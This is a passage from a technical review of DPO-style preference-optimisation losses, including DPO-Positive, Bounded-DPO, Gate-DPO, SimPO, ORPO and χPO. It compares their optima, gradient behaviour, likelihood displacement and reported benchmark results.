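DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues introduced in 2024, acts only when the preferred response drops below its reference probability:

L = −ln σ(X − βλ max(0, −a))

When a is negative, the loss pushes ln π(y_w) up (1 + λ) times as hard as it pushes ln π(y_l) down. When a is positive, the loss is the same as DPO's.

However, making the rejected response much less likely can offset the penalty. If the preferred response becomes ten times less likely and λ = 5, making the rejected response a million times less likely returns the loss to its starting value. For a single preference label, the loss still approaches zero as the rejected response's probability approaches zero, as long as the preferred response keeps some fixed nonzero probability. In a toy problem with four responses per prompt, Cho and colleagues found that DPO-Positive stopped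 the preferred response's probability from falling but sometimes barely raised it, and responses outside the data gained probability.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *BPO*, close this loophole by replacing the difference with a minimum:

L = −ln σ(min(βa, −κβb))

The constant κ lies between 0 and 1. Each step updates only the response that lags behind, which is the preferred one if βa is smaller and the rejected one otherwise. Suppressing the rejected response can't compensate for a low value of a. The one-label minimum is at π(y_w) = 1.

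Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained with this loss averaged 46.7% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 44.9% with DPO-Positive and 41.0% with DPO. Most of the lead over DPO comes from AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems.

### A smaller weight on the rejected response

Flex-DPO, proposed by Yan and colleagues, gives the two log-ratios separate constants:

L = −ln σ(β⁺a − β⁻b)

When β⁻ is below β⁺, the push on the rejected response is β⁻/β⁺ times the push on the preferred one, and the loss rises if both log-ratios fall equally. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (Mouiche and Bahi, 2026) describes a closely related method, DPO-Shift, which multiplies b by a factor f that is the same for every pair and can change during training. At any given training step, this is Flex-DPO with β⁻ = fβ⁺.

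Neither method rules out displacement. With f = 0.5, the loss still decreases if the preferred response's log-probability falls by one unit and the rejected response's falls by more than two. The one-label loss still approaches zero as the rejected response's probability does.

A smaller β⁻ doesn't always weaken the push on the rejected response. When a = 0 and b = −50, the push is 0.0007 at β⁻ = 0.1 but 0.0055 at β⁻ = 0.03, because the smaller β⁻ also shrinks the margin, which raises the sigmoid weight.

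Yan and colleagues report that Flex-DPO beat DPO, IPO and SLiC on two mathematics test sets. When they trained a model to write poems with β⁺ = 0.1, lowering β⁻ below about 0.08 no longer reliably helped. They warn that a very small β⁻ makes the method behave like supervised fine-tuning.

### Bounding the rejected response

Bounded-DPO, the method that Cho and colleagues propose, replaces the policy's probability for the rejected response with a mixture of the policy and the reference model. If ρ is the policy's share, the loss is

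L = −ln σ(βa − β ln[ρ exp(b) + 1 − ρ])

Relative to the push on the preferred response, the push on ln π(y_l) has the size

ρ exp(b) / [ρ exp(b) + 1 − ρ]

At ρ = 0.5, this ratio starts at 0.5. It falls to 0.09 when the rejected response has a tenth of its reference probability, and to 0.01 at a hundredth. The bound removes the diverging factor 1/π(y_l), which is why Cho and colleagues value it, but that factor never reaches the parameter updates. It is more useful that the bound limits how much the rejected response can add to the margin. At ρ = 0.5, even eliminating that response adds at most β ln 2, so any further improvement has to come from the preferred response. With a single label, the loss is lowest at π(y_w) = 1.

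The loss also sets a floor under the preferred response. If training starts at the reference model and every step lowers the loss, the bounded margin never drops below zero. Therefore

a ≥ ln[ρ exp(b) + 1 − ρ] ≥ ln(1 − ρ)

and the preferred response keeps at least a fraction 1 − ρ of its reference probability. The proof covers a single pair. With many pairs, the average loss can fall while the loss on one pair rises, so an individual preferred response can drop below the floor.

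### Gate-DPO

Mouiche and Bahi argue that the push on a rejected response does harm mainly once that response is already unlikely, as in the squeezing effect. Their Gate-DPO computes a separate factor for each pair:

L = −ln σ(β[a − g b]), with g = σ(50(s − t))

Here s is either the geometric mean of the rejected response's token probabilities or their 10th percentile, and t is a threshold. With the geometric mean and t = 0.10, the gate g is 0.99 at s = 0.2, 0.5 at s = 0.1 and 0.08 at s = 0.05. With the 10th percentile and t = 0.005, g never goes below 0.44.

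With the gate, the push on the rejected response is g times the push on the preferred one. The gate also shrinks the margin, so both pushes fade more slowly. If β = 0.1, a = 0, b = −50 and g = 0.1, DPO's margin is 5 and its weight is 0.007, while the gated margin is 0.5 and the weight is 0.378. The push on the preferred response is then 56 times DPO's, and the push on the rejected one is almost six times DPO's. Gating therefore changes the balance between the two pushes, but it doesn't always weaken the push on the rejected response.

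Training treats g as a constant when computing the gradient, although g changes with the policy. The updates therefore don't minimise any fixed loss function. On one label, training keeps pushing the preferred response up and the rejected one down at every finite margin, so Gate-DPO slows the drift towards an infinite margin but doesn't stop it.

### The regulariser inside the DPO loss

The DPO loss on a pair splits exactly into two parts:

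−ln σ(X) = −X/2 + ½[−ln σ(X) − ln σ(−X)]

The first part falls at a constant rate as the margin widens. The second part is lowest at X = 0 and is the same whichever response people preferred. *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2025) calls these the optimiser and the regulariser.

The regulariser needs no labels, so it could cover every pair of possible responses, but ordinary DPO applies it only to the labelled pairs, where it depends only on the gap. Guo and colleagues trace displacement to this simplification. They prove that if the regulariser covers all responses and an optimum exists, the probability of every response outside the data is multiplied by the same factor. Responses that win more often than they lose are multiplied by a larger factor, and the others by a smaller one. In a language model, unseen responses hold almost all the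 probability, so their shared factor is close to 1 and the preferred response's probability can't fall far.

This clearly explains why the loss permits displacement, but not why training so often lowers both probabilities when the loss would equally allow both to rise.

Covering every response is impossible in practice, so the method combines all unseen responses into one "hyper response", H. For labelled pairs, the loss becomes

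L = −ln σ(r_w − r_l) − ½ Σ [ln σ(r_y − r_H) + ln σ(r_H − r_y)]

where r is the implicit reward and the sum runs over the preferred and rejected responses. The added terms act like comparisons with H that split evenly. Both models give H a probability of almost 1, so the researchers set r_H to zero. The one-label minimum is then at r_w = 0.756 and r_l = −0.756, a margin of 1.51. In this form, the method closely resembles Cal-DPO, since every pair has the same finite target for each response.

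Guo and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback and picked the best β for each method. Their method had a length-controlled win rate of 20.2% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 18.4% for DPO, and scored 29.0 on IFEval, compared with 19.2 for DPO. DPO was slightly ahead on the science questions of ARC. When they trained Pythia-6.9B at β = 0.1, DPO's answers grew much longer and its win rate dropped during training, while answer length and win rate stayed steady with their method.

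### Which repairs keep the RLHF optimum?

In the table, every comparison in the data is between A and B, β = 1, and each response has its own adjustable probability. The repairs use α = 1, λ = 1, β⁻ = β⁺/2 and ρ = 0.5.

| Loss | Minimum for one label for A | Minimum with 80% of labels for A (A, B, C) | RLHF objective in the 80% case |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF optimum, for comparison | 0.80, 0.16, 0.04 | 0.80, 0.16, 0.04 | 0.916 |
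| DPO | B at zero, A anything above zero | any policy with A five times as likely as B | varies |
| Supervised term | always A | 0.82, 0.18, 0 | 0.875 |
| DPO-Positive | B at zero, A anything above zero | 0.72, 0.28, 0 | 0.837 |
| Flex-DPO or DPO-Shift | B at zero, A anything above zero | 0.82, 0.18, 0 | 0.875 |
| Bounded-DPO | always A | 0.78, 0.22, 0 | 0.867 |
| Proximalized, with C as H | 0.79, 0.14, 0.07 | 0.68, 0.23, 0.09 | 0.869 |

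The RLHF optimum is a solution of the population DPO loss, but so are infinitely many other policies. None of the repairs has the RLHF optimum as its solution. In the 80% case, each repair gives a single policy, with a small bias.

The supervised term, DPO-Positive, Flex-DPO, DPO-Shift and Bounded-DPO all eliminate C, because raising A and B together lowers the loss. The BPO loss has the same bias. The bias looks harmless here because C has little probability to lose, but in a language model, unseen responses hold nearly all the probability, and the bias favours memorising the labelled responses.

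Proximalized preference optimization avoids that pressure by assuming that people would be evenly split between C and each of the others, which is true for B but not for A. If people compared every pair of responses, the full regulariser would recover the population DPO loss and, with it, the RLHF optimum. Gate-DPO also does not reach the optimum unless every gate equals 1.

### Changes in likelihood on Pythia-410M

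Mouiche and Bahi compared these methods on Pythia-410M, using β = 0.1 and about 5,000 pairs from the Helpful and Harmless data. The table gives average changes in log-probability relative to the fine-tuned starting model. The unrelated responses include answers to other prompts and scrambled words.

| Method | Preferred | Rejected | Unrelated | Growth in log-ratio gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −11.90 | −26.35 | −27.55 | 14.45 |
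| DPO-Shift | −10.60 | −25.40 | −25.07 | 14.81 |
| IPO | −0.95 | −9.43 | −7.82 | 8.48 |
| Cal-DPO | +1.03 | −6.74 | −3.02 | 7.77 |
| Gate-DPO, geometric mean | +1.17 | −7.31 | −1.42 | 8.48 |
| Gate-DPO, 10th percentile | +1.30 | −7.60 | −3.86 | 8.90 |

Gating reversed the fall in the likelihood of preferred responses, but Cal-DPO did almost as well without a gate. IPO removed most of the fall, although its loss controls only the gap between preferred and rejected responses. DPO-Shift hardly helped, which is consistent with its loss, since the average changes DPO produced in this run would lower the DPO-Shift loss even with f = 0.5.

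The sizes of these effects are uncertain. An appendix varies the gate's threshold on the same model, with what the paper describes as the same training budget. There, the preferred responses changed by −4.84 under DPO and by +3.50 and +3.93 under the two gates. The directions match the earlier results, but DPO's fall is less than half as large.

Tests on larger models show that displacement depends on the model and the data. On the Helpful and Harmless data, DPO lowered the log-probability of preferred responses by 6.24 for Qwen1.5-7B but by only 0.06 for LLaMA-7B. On UltraFeedback, it raised that log-probability by 1.13 for LLaMA-7B. Gate-DPO raised the log-probability of preferred responses in all eight combinations of four models and two datasets. For LLaMA-7B on the Helpful and Harmless data, where DPO had caused little displacement, the percentile gate also raised the log-probability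 of rejected responses by 0.08, so training no longer suppressed them at all.

### Likelihood is a limited measure of quality

A rise in the preferred responses' likelihood doesn't prove that the policy is better. The RLHF optimum itself lowers the likelihood of a preferred response that is merely the better of two poor ones, and it should lower the likelihood of scrambled text too. DPO's larger gap on Pythia-410M doesn't show overshooting either. At β = 0.1, the gap corresponds to an average margin of 1.4, which the RLHF optimum has when about 81% of people agree on which response is better. The gated margins of 0.85 to 0.89 correspond to about 70% agreement.

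Cho and colleagues also found in their benchmark scores that likelihood and quality are distinct. They trained Qwen2.5 models on UltraFeedback for the IFEval tests and on a reasoning dataset for GSM8K.

| Method | IFEval, 0.5B model | IFEval, 7B model | GSM8K, 0.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.25 | 72.73 | 27.45 |
| DPO with supervised term | 25.95 | 73.53 | 26.91 |
| DPO-Positive | 26.46 | 72.46 | 29.04 |
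| Bounded-DPO | 27.15 | 74.28 | 29.95 |

Training with the supervised term, which pushes the preferred response's likelihood up most strongly, gave the lowest score in mathematics. Bounded-DPO scored highest throughout, but each result comes from a single run. IFEval has only 541 prompts, so each of its scores has a standard error of roughly two points, which is about the size of Bounded-DPO's lead over DPO.

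The evidence that gating improves answers is weaker still. Mouiche and Bahi had GPT-4 and GPT-5.4 compare answers to 30 prompts, and report win rates of 52.0% to 68.7% for the gated versions across all 32 comparisons. The judges chose the answer closer in meaning to a reference. Many answers on both sides repeated the same words. Each comparison ran twice with the same random seeds, so the repeats add little independent evidence. The percentages are also puzzling, because two runs of 30 prompts give 60 judgments, and no whole number of wins out of 60 gives 52.0% or 68.7%.

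### Filtering pairs instead of changing the loss

In the refusal experiment by Razin and colleagues, using CHES scores to filter out pairs with similar responses raised refusal rates more than adding a supervised term did. The filter tended to remove pairs in which both responses were refusals or both complied with the unsafe request. Training only on either kind of pair lowered refusal rates. The supervised term may help less because, when both responses comply, the preferred response is itself harmful and the term makes it more likely.

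## What changes when the reference model or the KL penalty is replaced?

DPO's derivation needs a reference model and a KL penalty, and most fixes so far keep both. SimPO and ORPO drop the reference model, while χPO keeps it and adds a stronger penalty. Each change also moves the policy that minimizes the loss away from the RLHF optimum.

### SimPO

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, use the policy's average log-probability per token as the implicit reward. With |y| for the length of a response in tokens, the loss is

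L = −ln σ(M − γ), with M = (β/|y_w|) ln π(y_w) − (β/|y_l|) ln π(y_l)

and its gradient is

∇L = −β σ(γ − M) [(1/|y_w|) ∇ ln π(y_w) − (1/|y_l|) ∇ ln π(y_l)]

Meng and colleagues based the reward on a response's average log-probability because a model generates text from its own probabilities, without using a reference model. After DPO training, the preferred response still had a lower average log-probability than the rejected one in almost half of the training pairs that DPO's implicit reward ranked correctly.

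They call the constant γ a target reward margin, but like other offsets inside a logistic loss, it leaves the best margin for a single label infinite. DPO has an offset too, and it differs from pair to pair:

γ_ref = β ln[π_ref(y_w)/π_ref(y_l)]

In the running example with β = 1, this offset is 0.22 for A over B and −1.39 for C over B. DPO therefore requires a smaller final probability for C, because C was rare under the starting model. SimPO uses the same offset regardless of which response the starting model favoured.

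The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in percent. The "Base" models had only supervised fine-tuning on open data before preference training, and the "Instruct" models were released chat models.

| Method | Mistral-Base | Mistral-Instruct | Llama-3-Base | Llama-3-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 8.4 | 17.1 | 6.2 | 26.0 |
| DPO | 15.1 | 26.8 | 18.2 | 40.3 |
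| ORPO | 14.7 | 24.5 | 12.2 | 28.5 |
| SimPO | 21.5 | 32.1 | 22.0 | 44.7 |
| SimPO with γ = 0 | 16.8 | 30.9 | not reported | not reported |
| SimPO without length normalisation | 11.9 | 19.1 | not reported | not reported |
| DPO with length normalisation | 21.0 | 21.7 | not reported | not reported |

On Mistral-Base, adding length normalisation alone raised DPO's score almost to SimPO's, so dropping the reference model probably contributed little there. On Mistral-Instruct, length normalisation made DPO worse. Meng and colleagues attribute the difference to the data, which had a strong length bias only for Mistral-Base.

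SimPO's loss has no term that keeps the policy near its starting point, yet Meng and colleagues found a fairly small KL divergence. They attribute this to a low learning rate, varied data and the robustness of language models. However, they measured the divergence on preferred responses from held-out data, so the measurement could miss a shift towards responses outside the data. They also acknowledge that SimPO could in principle reach a low loss while its answers degenerate. When they raised the target reward margin γ, the share of held-out pairs ranked correctly kept rising, but the win rate rose and then fell.

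Chat scores can also improve while performance on other tasks falls. With a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, SimPO raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's win rate from 26.0% to 53.7% but cut its score on a mathematics test from 78.5 to 57.4. At 4 × 10⁻⁷, the win rate was 38.8% and the mathematics score was 77.9. Gemma-2-9B's mathematics score barely changed while its win rate rose from 51.1% to 72.4%.

### What length normalisation does

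DPO weights every token of a response by βσ(−X), while SimPO weights it by βσ(γ − M)/|y|. If the sigmoid factors are equal, DPO at β = 0.1 and SimPO at β = 2 give the same weight to each token of a 20-token response, but SimPO's weight is a tenth of DPO's for a 200-token response. If all the token gradients point the same way, doubling a response's length doubles its contribution to DPO's gradient and leaves its contribution to SimPO's unchanged. If the token gradients are unrelated, the contribution grows by a factor of √2 in DPO and shrinks by the same factor in SimPO. Long responses therefore can't dominate a SimPO batch merely by having more tokens.

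The gradient with respect to the rejected response's probability behaves quite differently. When that probability is tiny, SimPO's is proportional to

π(y_l)^(β/|y_l| − 1)

which diverges for any response longer than β tokens. For 200 tokens and β = 2, the exponent is −0.99, compared with −0.9 for DPO at β = 0.1. By the test that Tan and Yan and colleagues apply to DPO, SimPO should be even less stable, although its parameter gradient gives each token of a long response less weight.

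Length normalisation matters more when the loss has no reference model, because longer responses have lower total log-probabilities. Suppose the preferred response has 200 tokens, the rejected one has 100, and both average −0.9 per token. With β = 0.1, the scaled margin in total log-probability is −9, so the pair gets a gradient weight of 0.9999. If the shorter response is preferred instead, the margin is +9 and the weight is 0.0001. The policy then learns almost entirely from pairs in which the longer response was preferred. DPO avoids this at the start of training because subtracting the reference model's log-probabilities cancels the difference.

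Without length normalisation, SimPO produced long, repetitive text. On held-out responses, the rank correlation between length and average log-probability was 0.82 for this version, compared with 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for full SimPO. With normalisation, SimPO's answers on AlpacaEval 2 were still 13% to 26% longer than DPO's in three of the four settings, and 3% shorter in the fourth. SimPO's higher length-controlled win rates suggest that length alone doesn't explain its lead over DPO.

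### ORPO

ORPO, short for odds ratio preference optimisation, combines supervised fine-tuning and preference training in one loss. *RainbowPO* (2024) gives it in terms of p(y) = exp[ln π(y)/|y|], the geometric mean of a response's token probabilities:

L = −ln p(y_w) − λ ln σ(O)

O = ln{p(y_w)/[1 − p(y_w)]} − ln{p(y_l)/[1 − p(y_l)]}

Since the derivative of the log-odds with respect to ln p is 1/(1 − p), the gradient is

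∇L = −∇ ln p(y_w) − λ σ(−O) {∇ ln p(y_w)/[1 − p(y_w)] − ∇ ln p(y_l)/[1 − p(y_l)]}

With p(y_w) = 0.5, p(y_l) = 0.4 and λ = 0.1, ORPO pushes the log-probability of the preferred response up with weight 1.08 and that of the rejected response down with weight 0.07, so at this λ it is mostly supervised fine-tuning.

The factor 1/(1 − p) doesn't make the gradient at the logits explode, even when the model considers a rejected response nearly certain. The derivative of each token's log-probability with respect to its own logit is 1 minus the token's probability. The average of these derivatives is at most 1 − p, because p is the geometric mean of the token probabilities and can't exceed their arithmetic mean. The preference term's gradients on the logits of a response's own tokens therefore sum to at most λ in magnitude.

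Hong, Lee and Thorne argue in *ORPO* (2024) that a ratio of probabilities would suppress rejected responses too strongly when preference training happens alongside supervised training. For the log odds ratio O to reach ln 4, for example, the average token probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses only have to be 2/3 and 1/3, a ratio of two. With a loss based on the probability ratio, that ratio would have to be four. The difference depends on length normalisation, because a whole response might have a probability of 10⁻⁸², where odds and probabilities are practically the same.

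No derivation connects ORPO to the RLHF objective. Its loss for one label is lowest when the policy always gives the preferred response. If 80% of labels favour A over B, each response is a single token and λ = 1, the loss is lowest when the policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.70, 0.30 and 0, whatever the reference model was. At those probabilities, the RLHF objective is 0.823, compared with 0.916 at its optimum. ORPO's supervised term may still protect other abilities. In Meng and colleagues' tests, ORPO raised Mistral-Base's score on the mathematics test GSM8K from 28.1 to 42.2, while DPO and SimPO lowered it to about 22. ORPO lowered the scores of the two Instruct models by about four points.

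### SimPO as maximum-entropy RLHF

Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, connect SimPO to an objective that rewards randomness instead of closeness to a reference model:

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) + αH(π), with H(π) = −Σ π(y) ln π(y)

H is the entropy of the policy, which is highest when all responses are equally likely. The optimum is π(y) = exp(r(y)/α)/Z, so

r(y) = α ln π(y) + α ln Z

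As in DPO, the last term cancels from the Bradley–Terry model, which leaves

L = −ln σ(α ln π(y_w) − α ln π(y_l))

This is SimPO without length normalisation or the offset γ. Çağatan and Akgün present both as practical additions that don't follow from the derivation. Length normalisation breaks the derivation, because the last term becomes α ln Z/|y|, which cancels only if both responses have the same length.

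Maximum-entropy RLHF is ordinary RLHF with a uniform reference model, so its exact optimum puts most of the probability on random text unless sensible responses have much higher rewards. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴⁰ strings of 200 tokens. A sensible response would need a reward about 2,160α above that of random text just to be as likely as all those strings together. Normalising by length lowers the required gap to about 10.8β, which is still large. In practice, SimPO depends on starting from a good model and not moving too far from it.

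Çağatan and Akgün tested whether the objective works when the policy learns from its own samples. They used reinforcement learning to train Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, with a learned reward plus a length-normalised entropy bonus, −(β/|y|) ln π(y), and compared the bonus with the usual KL penalty. GPT-4o-mini judged the summaries against reference summaries.

At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, RLHF with a KL penalty worked well, but the runs that used an entropy bonus instead soon over-optimised at all three model sizes. At 10⁻⁷, the 1-billion-parameter model trained stably and beat its fine-tuned starting point, but it did about as well without the entropy bonus. The 2.8-billion-parameter model never beat its starting point, even at 5 × 10⁻⁸. The 6.9-billion-parameter model was stable at 10⁻⁷. Each setting had only one run, so the odd result for the 2.8-billion-parameter model could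 be due to chance.

The KL divergence between successive policies kept growing in the entropy runs. Very tight limits on the size of each policy update didn't prevent this for the 2.8-billion-parameter model. Çağatan and Akgün explain that the KL penalty pulls the policy back when it drifts, while the entropy bonus doesn't. For a strange 50-token response whose log-probability averages −2 per token under the policy and −8 under the reference model, the entropy term adds 2β to the reward, while the KL term subtracts 300β.

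Reversing the sign of the entropy term, so that training rewarded low entropy, prevented over-optimisation in the smallest model at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, but no setting gave stable improvement in the 2.8-billion-parameter model. Entropy therefore contributes to the problem, but the missing KL penalty seems to matter more.

These failures don't carry over directly to SimPO, which trains on a fixed set of responses. Çağatan and Akgün suggest that the offset γ replaces what the reference model contributes in that setting. In support, they found that the reference model's log-odds stayed in a narrow range during a DPO run. But they plotted batch averages, which hide the variation between pairs. In Yang and colleagues' data, the standard deviation across pairs was 46.7, so one constant can't replace the reference model on every pair.

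### χPO and the price of a large increase

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL penalty is too weak to prevent over-optimisation. Their method, χPO, changes one line of DPO. If ρ(y) = π(y)/π_ref(y), DPO's implicit reward is β ln ρ, and χPO's is β(ρ + ln ρ). The loss becomes

L = −ln σ(β[ρ_w + ln ρ_w − ρ_l − ln ρ_l])

The extra term comes from adding a chi-squared divergence to the KL penalty:

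χ²(π ‖ π_ref) = ½ Σ π_ref(y) [ρ(y) − 1]²

The derivative with respect to π(y) is ln ρ + 1 for the KL divergence and ρ − 1 for the chi-squared term, so their sum is ρ + ln ρ. At the optimum, the reward equals β times this sum plus a constant that is the same for every response to the prompt. The constant cancels when the reward of one response in a pair is subtracted from the other's.

The table shows how much extra reward a response needs for the optimal policy to raise its probability by a given factor. The baseline is the reward of a response whose probability doesn't change.

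| Increase in probability | KL penalty | KL plus chi-squared |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.69β | 1.69β |
| 10 times | 2.30β | 11.3β |
| 100 times | 4.61β | 104β |
| 1,000 times | 6.91β | 1,006β |

Let ρ be the ratio of the policy's probability for a response to the reference model's. Under the KL penalty, the extra reward needed per unit increase in ρ is β/ρ, which shrinks towards zero as ρ grows. With the chi-squared term added in χPO, it is β(1 + 1/ρ), which never falls below β. If the reward of a rare, bad response is overestimated by 7β, that response can become a thousand times more likely under the KL penalty, but only roughly six times more likely under χPO.

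When people compare every pair many times, χPO and the reference-free loss lead to different policies in the running example. The table assumes β = 1 and single-token responses, so length normalisation has no effect.

| Loss | A | B | C | RLHF objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.916 |
| SimPO with γ = 0 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.793 |
| SimPO with γ = 1 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.874 |
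| χPO | 0.67 | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0.870 |

χPO keeps the reference model's four-to-one ratio between B and C, which have equal rewards. SimPO makes them equally likely because it has no record of that ratio.

χPO's protection has gaps. Its loss, like DPO's, covers only the two responses in a pair, so comparisons between A and B can't stop C from gaining probability. The logarithm also still goes to minus infinity as a rejected response disappears, so the best margin for one label is infinite unless developers cap it.

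The extra term can also produce a real gradient explosion. The gradient on each log-probability has size βσ(−X)(1 + ρ), and the factor ρ reaches the parameters. If a rejected 200-token response has gained 0.05 in log-probability per token, ρ is about 22,000. At β = 0.1, the gradient on its log-probability is then about 2,200, whereas DPO's cannot exceed 0.1. Capping the margin or the ratio would prevent this. Çağatan and Akgün report that they could not reproduce the benefits of chi-squared regularisation, but give no details.

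### The guarantee and the coverage it needs

Huang and colleagues prove that χPO can learn a good policy from a limited number of comparisons if the data cover that policy well. Coverage means that the responses a policy tends to give also appear often enough in the data. When the data come from the reference model, a common measure is

C(π) = Σ π(y)²/π_ref(y)

which is the average of ρ over the policy's own responses. A value of 1 means that the policy equals the reference model, and higher values mean poorer coverage. In the running example, C is 1.36 for the RLHF optimum, 2 for always answering A and 10 for always answering C.

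The guarantee requires only single-policy coverage (also called single-policy concentrability). The number of comparisons needed depends on the coverage coefficient C(π) of the good policy that χPO has to match, not on that of the worst-covered policy. The chi-squared divergence equals [C(π) − 1]/2, so the penalty directly discourages policies that the data cover poorly.

For long responses, even one useful policy may be poorly covered. By Jensen's inequality, C is at least exp(KL). One of Kruzhilov's DPO runs ended with a KL divergence of 0.54 per token. Over a 200-token response, that adds up to 108, so C is at least 10⁴⁶. A guarantee that depends on C has no practical use for a policy that far from the reference model. χPO also doesn't rule out every kind of reward hacking, since Rashidinejad and Tian's result on underrated good responses applies to it too under some settings.

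### Logistic and squared losses compared

Coverage also appears in a theory that treats many of these losses together. Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025), in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, study losses that depend on

z = ln[π(y_w)/μ(y_w)] − ln[π(y_l)/μ(y_l)]

where μ is a base policy. Setting μ to the reference model gives DPO with a logistic loss and IPO with a squared loss. A uniform μ removes the reference model, as SimPO does, but the theory doesn't cover SimPO's length normalisation.

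Their theorem bounds how far a trained policy π can be from a benchmark policy π*. Up to constant factors,

KL(π* ‖ π) ≤ √(ε/c) + √(Cε/c) + exp(R) Cε/c

Here ε is the amount by which the policy's population loss exceeds the benchmark's, and C measures how well the data cover π*. R bounds the size of the log-ratio gaps, and c measures the curvature of the loss, which is how quickly the loss rises as the policy moves away from the benchmark.

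The theorem assumes that log-probabilities are bounded and that some allowed policy minimises the expected loss on every pair at once. The loss must also be "proper", meaning that the agreement rate for a pair can be recovered from the loss's minimum. The logistic and squared losses are proper, but the plain hinge loss isn't, because its minimum is at the same point for any clear majority.

Squared loss has the same curvature everywhere, while logistic loss flattens as the gap grows. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that squared loss gives the better bound. However, the bound compares each loss to a different benchmark. For logistic loss with the reference model as μ, the benchmark is the RLHF optimum under the Bradley–Terry model. For squared loss, the benchmark is the RLHF optimum only if people's preference rates are linear in the reward difference, which often can't hold. If 80% prefer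 a first response to a second and 80% prefer the second to a third, the linear model would require 110% to prefer the first to the third, while Bradley–Terry gives 94%. The bound therefore doesn't show that IPO, which uses squared loss, gets closer to the RLHF optimum.

The exponential term also makes the bound very loose for real text. If a 200-token response averages −0.9 per token, the assumptions require R to be at least 720, so exp(R) exceeds 10³⁰⁰.

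Agarwal and colleagues compared logistic and squared loss, using either the reference model or a uniform policy as the base policy. They trained a 770-million-parameter T5 model to summarise Reddit posts, and Gemini 1.0 Ultra compared its summaries with the starting model's. With either base policy, the win rate under logistic loss peaked after about 2,000 steps and then collapsed, while under squared loss it improved at a similar rate and stayed stable. The probabilities of both the preferred and rejected responses also fell much further with logistic loss. For squared loss, the reference model gave slightly but consistently better results than the uniform policy. For logistic loss, the uniform policy was slightly better early on, and the reference model did better only after both win rates had collapsed.

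At the end of training, the average log-ratio gap was 73 for DPO and 4.7 for IPO. Agarwal and colleagues report curvatures of 0.00066 and 2.0 at those points, in terms of βz. The DPO value makes the bound look worse than it has to be. If 80% of people agree on a pair, the 20% who disagree make the population loss rise steadily beyond the optimum, and the effective curvature between the optimum and DPO's final margin is about 0.055.

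Agarwal and colleagues' experiment still gives evidence that a finite target can prevent a late collapse, but it conflicts with Tang and colleagues' finding that tuned losses perform about equally well on summarisation. Agarwal and colleagues tried only three values of β, none above 1, whereas the best β for logistic loss in Tang and colleagues' experiments was about 10.

### What losses of this form can't do together

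Hu, He and Wipf (2024), in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization*, ask whether a different function of ρ could do better. They consider any loss of the form

L = ψ(m(ρ_w) − m(ρ_l))

where m is an increasing function and ψ has a single valley. DPO and IPO use m = ln, and χPO without a cap also fits, with m(ρ) = ρ + ln ρ.

The standard in their analysis is the policy whose probabilities directly match people's preferences:

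P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = π*(y₁)/[π*(y₁) + π*(y₂)]

In the running example, π* gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.67, 0.17 and 0.17. Hu and colleagues prove, under mild conditions, that no loss in the family can both improve the policy on prompts where the reference model is far from π* and leave it unchanged where the reference model already equals π*. For instance, if the reference model already gives the probabilities above, DPO with β = 1 moves the policy to 0.89, 0.06 and 0.06.

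The new policy is the exact RLHF optimum for that reference model, and its expected reward rises from 0.924 to 1.232. It fails only by their standard, because its response probabilities no longer match preference rates. That match matters if the aim is to preserve a variety of answers.

A second theorem shows that no loss in the family gives both the reference model under a strong penalty and π* as the penalty vanishes, which Hu and colleagues consider the ideal behavior. As the penalty vanishes, DPO, IPO and the RLHF optimum all approach a policy that always gives the most preferred response. Changing the divergence doesn't solve the one-label problem either, because the best policies of many such versions, like DPO's, don't depend on the reference model at any β.

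Their third theorem shows that DPO and RLHF can have different optima when something such as early stopping or weight decay restricts the policy. In a three-response test, the two methods agreed without weight decay and differed more as it increased.

To meet their first two criteria, Hu and colleagues propose a loss called TYPO:

L = −ln σ(ln π(y_w) − ln π(y_l)) + λ KL(π_ref ‖ π)

The first term is the maximum-entropy loss with α = 1. The second penalises the policy for making the reference model's responses unlikely, including those outside the preference pairs. Training can estimate this penalty from the reference model's samples, without sampling from the policy. The displaced policy that mostly answers C has a penalty of 2.40λ, although its DPO loss is as low as the RLHF optimum's. With a very small λ, TYPO matched the intended probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in a toy problem, while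 DPO and IPO put all the probability on the first response.

Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Preference Optimization*, extend the first two theorems to any target policy that isn't deterministic. They rename the approach EXPO and add a squared loss:

L = {p − [λp_ref + 1 − λ]}²

Here p is π(y_w)/[π(y_w) + π(y_l)], and p_ref is the same fraction under the reference model. Averaged over people's labels, the target is a mixture of the reference model's preference and the true agreement rate. At λ = 0.5, the target for A over B is about 0.68. With Pythia 2.8B, both versions of EXPO had higher GPT-4 win rates than DPO and IPO on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data.

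The squared version may have difficulty correcting badly ranked long responses, because its gradient contains the factor p(1 − p). If the log-probabilities of two responses differ by 46.7, that factor is about 5 × 10⁻²¹. Such a pair has almost no effect on training unless developers rescale the log-probabilities, for example by length.

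## How much does the loss matter beside the training data and tuning?

Most of the experiments so far kept the data fixed and changed the loss. When researchers tune several losses with similar care, those that depend only on the gap between the two responses often score within a point or two of each other. Changing the source of the responses, or settings such as β and the learning rate, can affect the results much more.

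### On-policy and off-policy data

Preference data are on-policy if the responses come from the model being trained, and off-policy if they come from people, other models or an older dataset. Strictly speaking, a fixed dataset can be on-policy only at the first training step, because each update changes the model. Online DPO therefore samples and labels new pairs during training.

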